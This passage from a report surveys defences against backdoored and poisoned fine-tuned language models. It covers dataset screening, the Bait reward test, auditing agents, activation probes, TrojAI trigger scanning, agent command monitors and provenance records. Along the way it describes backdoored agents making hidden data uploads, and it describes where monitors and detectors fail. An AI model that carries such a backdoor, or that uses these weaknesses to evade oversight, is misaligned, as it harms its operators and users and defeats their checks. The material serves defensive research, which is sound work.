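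Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions its work requires. An engineer who trains models doesn't need permission to replace the model in use, and without it, neither the engineer nor someone who steals the engineer's password can replace the model. Permissions also have to end when they are no longer needed, as the Beijing case of the deleted files showed. Operators need to limit their own systems' permissions too, since Unit 42 found that Google's training jobs ran with far more access than they needed. Least privilege does little to stop a person from misusing access that their job requires.

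The customer or the operator can screen the dataset for suspicious examples, but attackers can defeat this screening. Egler and colleagues ran eight attack datasets through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged nothing in most of them. A moderation tool is also a poor fit for Northwind's problem, because an inflated stock order contains nothing offensive. The company would do better to compare the training examples with its own purchase records.

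None of these measures affects a dishonest operator or a backdoor that is already in the base model.

### During training

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed the trusted computational graph as a defence against their own blind attack. The attack has to run the model on made-up inputs, which adds operations to the graph connecting the inputs to the loss. A developer can record the graph of the honest training code in advance and protect the record from changes. While the real job runs, a monitor compares the job's graph with the record. For a simple classifier, the honest graph has one path through the model to the loss, and the attack adds a second path that joins the first in a weighted sum.

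The monitor needs access to the running job, so the method suits custom training jobs, where either the customer or the operator could apply it. It works best for a company that uses the same loss many times. A research group that changes its loss every day would have to approve a new graph every day, and some legitimate losses, such as DPO, also run the model on several texts. The method can't detect poisoned examples, because they pass through an unmodified graph. The operator of a training API would also have nothing to compare, because the server always runs the same simple loss.

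An operator can also limit what a loss function may compute. But weighted cross-entropy is enough for a simple backdoor, so strict limits would probably hinder honest customers more than attackers.

Logs are more promising, at least for a customer that worries about its own staff. Northwind could send its training requests, which contain the tokens and their weights, through a company server that keeps a copy. A program could then flag any example that isn't in the approved dataset, even if nobody knew the trigger. The confidential data would also stay with Northwind. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, so the company could compare only the prompts with the dataset.

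### Testing the customer's reward function

When a customer supplies a reward function, the operator can test it without reading its code. Huang and colleagues designed Bait to do this during training. The operator first prepares a separate model that complies with harmful requests. Each round of training then has six steps:

1. The customer's environment supplies a prompt, and the model in training writes a group of answers (24 in the experiments).
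2. In randomly chosen groups, the operator replaces some of these answers, by default six, with answers from the harmful model. These are the bait, and the operator keeps their positions secret.
3. The customer's reward function scores the whole group.
4. The operator calculates the difference δ = (mean reward of the bait) − (mean reward of the other answers).
5. If δ is zero or more, the operator treats the reward function as harmful and reverses the sign of every reward in the group. If δ is below zero, it leaves the rewards alone.
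6. The operator discards the bait and updates the model on its own answers.

Suppose two bait answers get rewards of 9 and 8, and the model's own three answers get 1, 1 and 4. The averages are 8.5 and 2, so δ is 6.5 and the operator reverses the signs of the rewards. The model's own answers now have rewards of −1, −1 and −4, which give advantages of 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41, so the one that the customer's function scored highest of the three becomes less likely.

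The table gives averages over three runs in which, as before, a fifth of the prompts were harmful.

| Model and ordinary task | Harmful score, no defence → Bait | Accuracy at the task, no defence → Bait |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, card game | 28.6 → 6.8 | 91.9% → 95.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, card game | 37.1 → 9.5 | 99.0% → 99.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, card game | 11.2 → 7.0 | 100.0% → 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, simulated household tasks | 59.4 → 14.5 | 50.1% → 49.1% |
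| Qwen2.5-1.5B, simulated shopping | 61.1 → 22.0 | 62.0% → 61.1% |

Bait kept the 3-billion-parameter model about as safe as it was before training. It did less well on the last two tasks, where results also varied a lot between runs.

Bait missed fewer than 10 per cent of the groups that a harmful reward function had scored. False alarms were much more common, reaching 75 per cent of harmless groups early in training before falling. They did little damage because a model that hasn't yet learned the task gets every answer wrong, so every reward is zero, and so is δ. Bait classifies these groups as harmful, but reversing the sign of zero has no effect.

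That explanation depends on the kind of reward. The harmless tasks all used fixed rules that checked an answer against the known solution. If a customer instead rewards something graded, such as a polite tone, the bait might score better than the model's poor early answers. The operator would then train the model away from what the customer wanted. Huang and colleagues do not report testing this case.

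Honest customers would also bear some of the extra computing load. Each training step took 3.8 per cent longer and used 46.7 per cent more GPU memory, because the harmful model has to stay loaded. In a group with six bait answers, a quarter of the answers contribute nothing to the model's training, but the customer's function still has to score them.

Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defence. Bait then missed about 30 per cent of harmful groups, but the final model was no more harmful, because the attacker couldn't reliably tell the bait from the model's own answers. With only one bait answer per group, the protection was weaker and the harmful score reached 13.7. They tested only one such attacker and left others to future work.

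Bait works only if the operator itself generates the answers and updates the model. Huang and colleagues assume Tinker works this way, but Tinker lets the customer's program decide the order of those steps. The defence seems better suited to a managed service, where the customer supplies only the prompts and the reward function.

The experiments measured whether models stopped refusing harmful requests, and none involved a trigger. A reward function that favoured one of Northwind's suppliers would probably pass, since nothing in it would make the harmful model's answers score higher. Bait also has no effect on backdoors planted through poisoned examples or a custom loss.

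### Auditing the finished model

An operator can examine a model after training, before anyone uses it. Egler and colleagues gave this task to an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with a set of tools. The agent reads some of the training data, guesses what the data might have taught the model, and tests the guess on both the fine-tuned model and the original. For example, if a particular string keeps appearing in the data, the agent can add it to 330 harmful requests from a standard benchmark and see whether the fine-tuned model complies. The agent then assigns a risk score from 0 to 10, and the operator decides which scores are high enough to block a model.

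The researchers tested the agent on eight malicious fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, auditing each model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows how many audits of malicious models raised an alarm when the threshold allowed false alarms in 1 per cent of audits of harmless models.

| What the agent could use | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
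| Training data and questions | 20.3% |
| Training data, questions and an adaptable benchmark | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the whole dataset and a tool for running code | 56.2% |

Questions alone were almost useless, because the agent needed to see the data before it could choose what to ask. The best result was 90 alarms in 160 audits of malicious models. The false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is much less certain, because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits, which covered only five models. Even if the audits were independent, a true rate of 5 per cent would be consistent with this result.

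When another agent reviewed ten audits and then investigated further, using only the training data and questions, detection rose from 5.6 to 49.4 per cent with no false alarms. A single audit with those two tools cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning. Combining ten audits must cost at least ten times as much, which is still modest.

The model with a triggered backdoor received some of the highest risk scores. Egler and colleagues suspect that Claude had learned about this kind of backdoor from published research, so the result may not hold for unfamiliar ones. They also expect the agent to miss some triggers that depend on meaning. The agent also gave high scores to a harmless model trained on protein data, because it mistook its answers for false medical information.

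The auditor needs the dataset and both models. The operator of a dataset-upload service has all three, and the operator of a training API could use stored requests in place of the dataset. A company that buys a customised model could run the same audit if the seller handed over the data. But the method assumes that the original model is harmless, so it offers no protection against its publisher. It also looks for dangerous answers, so it could miss a backdoor that slightly inflates a stock order.

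### What an alarm is worth

The reported rates can be misleading because most customers are honest. Suppose an operator audits 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which one in 1,000 is malicious. With a detection rate of 56.2 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it should expect

- 10 × 0.562 ≈ 5.6 alarms about malicious jobs
- 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 99.9 alarms about honest jobs

The share of alarms that are correct is therefore

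5.6 / (5.6 + 99.9) ≈ 5.3%

About 19 out of 20 alarms would be about honest customers, and four or five malicious jobs would still get through. If the actual false-alarm rate were 5 per cent, only about 1 per cent of alarms would be correct. If attacks were more common, with one malicious job in 20, about three-quarters of alarms would be correct at the original false-alarm rate.

An operator that closed accounts based on these alarms would mostly punish honest customers. But staff could look closely at about 105 jobs, which they couldn't do for 10,000.

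### Reading the model's activations

An operator can also watch a fine-tuned model while it is in use. Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, used a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's activations. If h is the list of activations at the last token of a request, the usual form of such a probe is

p = σ(w·h + b)

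Here p is the estimated probability that the request is harmful, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The calculation adds almost nothing to the compute needed to run the model.

The probe was meant to catch harmful requests written in a cipher that a customer has taught the model. Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct separately on a range of harmless and malicious datasets, then trained a single probe on activations from many of the resulting models, in the hope that it would also work on a new customer's model.

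The probe caught every harmful request in the four ciphers used to train it. On three others it caught 96.8, 99.3 and 99.5 per cent, so the paper's claim of more than 99 per cent has one exception. A separate Claude model that read the requests was less consistent, catching every harmful request in two of those three ciphers but only 81 per cent in the third.

The probe's false-alarm rate is less clear. The paper describes it as "low to moderate". On models fine-tuned for ordinary purposes, the probe was right at least 99.6 per cent of the time, but those tests mixed harmless requests with harmful ones, so the figure reflects both false alarms and misses.

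Youstra and colleagues also found at least 100 independent patterns in the activations that could each separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They warn that a probe relying on one pattern may miss harm that shows up in another. They did not test attackers who knew about the probe, and their attacks had no hidden trigger like those in the experiments described earlier.

Reese and colleagues tested probes on triggered backdoors as part of TrojAI, the research programme behind their report. In language models with planted phrases, they calculated the difference between the average activations when a backdoor was active and when it wasn't. This difference gives a direction v, and they score a new input by calculating v·h, where h is the input's activations.

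A probe's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Across the backdoors in 40 models, the best probe for each averaged 0.935. The average was 0.998 when the planted response came straight after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later.

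These results show that an active backdoor can leave a clear signal inside a language model. But training each probe required examples with the trigger, and a defender who had such examples would already have found the backdoor.

Whoever runs the model can apply a probe if they can see its activations on every request, so an operator can't protect a model this way once a customer has downloaded the weights. An attacker with a custom training job could try to shape the activations during training, as the BadViM experiment did, though nobody has reported testing this against these probes.

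### Scanning a model for an unknown trigger

TrojAI's main aim was to detect backdoors in finished models without access to the training data. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had never seen. Reese and colleagues report that most of the successful work settled on two approaches.

Weight analysis checks a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the defender has a reference set of other models to learn from. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out.

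Trigger inversion searches for a trigger. For each answer y that an attacker might have chosen, the detector looks for a small change t that makes the model give that answer on many different inputs. In the notation used for the blind attack, it tries to minimise

average over x of L(f(Tₜ(x)), y)

where Tₜ(x) is the input x with the candidate trigger t added. If a tiny change works on almost every input, the model is suspicious. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the most successful approach in the programme, but it needs much more computation than weight analysis. An image classifier has a fixed list of possible answers to check. A language model can write almost anything, and its trigger could be any phrase or topic.

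In one test on language models, the best detectors from four teams all scored a perfect AUC of 1. The backdoors in that test used fixed phrases as both triggers and responses, and each worked at least 95 per cent of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. In an earlier test on smaller question-answering models, though, the median detector lost less than 0.05 of AUC on weaker backdoors.

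A perfect score on known kinds of backdoor doesn't mean a detector will work on new kinds. Many detectors were sensitive to details such as the learning rate used to train a model, and some overfitted to the set of models provided for one test. The programme didn't cover language models with more than about seven billion parameters. Reese and colleagues describe traditional detection as computationally infeasible for today's largest models.

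False alarms remained a problem throughout the programme, partly because of natural trojans in clean models. An AUC doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because it summarises performance across all possible thresholds. Anyone using one of these detectors would have to choose a threshold and measure the false-alarm rate on models like their own.

A major advantage of scanning is that anyone with the weights can do it, regardless of who planted the backdoor. Once a scan has found a backdoor, the programme's removal methods could weaken it, but the defender couldn't be sure that nothing was left. If Northwind found a backdoor planted by its own employee, retraining from the base model with reviewed code and data would be safer than trying to repair the weights.

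### Watching what an agent does

A backdoored agent can do harm only by acting, and a monitor can check each action before it happens. Pallakonda and colleagues built such a monitor to detect the hidden uploads in their SilentCall experiment. A small classifier first labels every command safe, warning or critical. Critical commands go to a language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies them.

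They tested several versions on 10,007 commands.

| Monitor | Uploads caught | Legitimate commands flagged | Average delay per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Classifier and Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| Classifier and GPT-5-nano | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| Classifier and Qwen3.5-0.8B | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The recommended version uses Qwen3.5-2B. If an agent made 1,000 legitimate commands a day, this version would wrongly stop about 17 of them. The smallest language model let through two uploads that the classifier had already flagged.

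Every malicious command in the test was the same upload, so the detection rate shows that the monitor could recognise one dangerous command in many different conversations, but not how well it would catch others. The false-alarm rate is better evidence because the legitimate commands were varied.

Anyone who runs an agent can use this monitor, whoever planted the backdoor, because it needs no access to the weights. But it only works when the harm comes from a suspicious command. Northwind's model would send a normal-looking order for slightly too much stock, so the company would need a different check, such as comparing the order with an ordinary sales forecast.

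Pallakonda and colleagues found two tests that reliably separated the poisoned models from the clean ones, which standard safety benchmarks didn't do. One test raises the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At a very high temperature, the poisoned models made the hidden upload on 2.1 to 4.1 per cent of ordinary prompts without the trigger, so testing a poisoned model on 1,000 prompts should produce at least 20 uploads. Models trained only on clean data never made the upload in 12,000 attempts. However, the researchers recognised the upload by its exact text, which a real defender wouldn't know.

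The other method measures how far fine-tuning has moved the weights from those of the base model. On the main measure, the poisoned models had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as clean ones. A defender has to train a clean model with the same recipe for comparison, so the method is more realistic for a large site that distributes models than for an ordinary buyer.

### Records of how a model was made

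A provenance record lists what went into a model. Spoczynski and colleagues designed Atlas to keep such records, and AIBoMGen, a research prototype, produces a signed version called an AI bill of materials. Such a record can include fingerprints of the dataset, the training code, the base model and the finished weights, which would reveal any later change to them.

These records show which code and data somebody used, but not whether they were harmless. If Northwind's employee trained on poisoned examples, an accurate record would contain the fingerprint of the poisoned dataset and a valid signature. On a training API, the operator can record the requests it receives but can't verify a loss function that stayed on the customer's machine.

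Records are most useful against substitution. When Hadad replaced a model during its upload to Google, checking the file against a signed fingerprint would have revealed the change, provided the fingerprint was stored where he couldn't reach it. Records also help when a company learns that a dataset was poisoned, because it can look up every model trained on that dataset.

A dishonest operator could sign a false record, so a customer might also want the training replicated at several clouds or the operator's calculations audited.

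### Which defences work against whom

The table combines the published results with judgements based on the information available to each defence. "Supplier" covers both the publisher of a base model and the seller of a customised one.

| Defence | Who can apply it | Insider at the customer | Operator | Supplier | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review and separate approval | Customer | Strong, if the reviewers are independent | None | None | Some, against altered code |
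| Least privilege | Customer and operator | Some | Some, against the operator's staff | None | Strong, against stolen logins |
| Dataset screening | Customer or operator | Some | None | Some, if a seller shares its data | Some, against poisoned data |
| Trusted computational graph | Whoever can watch the job | Some, against an altered loss | None | None | Some, against an altered loss |
| Logs of tokens and weights | Customer or operator | Strong, if someone compares them with the approved data | None | Some, against a seller | Some, after an intrusion |
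| Bait | Operator | Only against openly harmful rewards | None | Only against a seller with such rewards | Only against such rewards sent from a stolen account |
| Auditing agent | Anyone with the data and both models | Some | Little, if the operator hides the data it used | Some against a seller, none against a publisher | Some |
| Activation probe | Whoever runs the model | Unproven for unknown triggers | None if the operator runs the model | Unproven for unknown triggers | Unproven for unknown triggers |
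| Weight analysis and trigger inversion | Anyone with the weights | Some, mainly on smaller models | Some, if the customer has the weights | Some, mainly on smaller models | Some, mainly on smaller models |
| Monitor for an agent's commands | Anyone who runs the agent | Some, against dangerous commands | Some, if the customer runs the agent | Some, against dangerous commands | Some, against dangerous commands |
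| Provenance records | Customer, operator and supplier | Helps an investigation | Little, if the operator signs them | Helps to trace a bad model | Strong, against replaced files |
| Replicated or auditable training | Customer, with the operators' help | None | Strong, under the method's assumptions | None | Some, against tampering at the operator |
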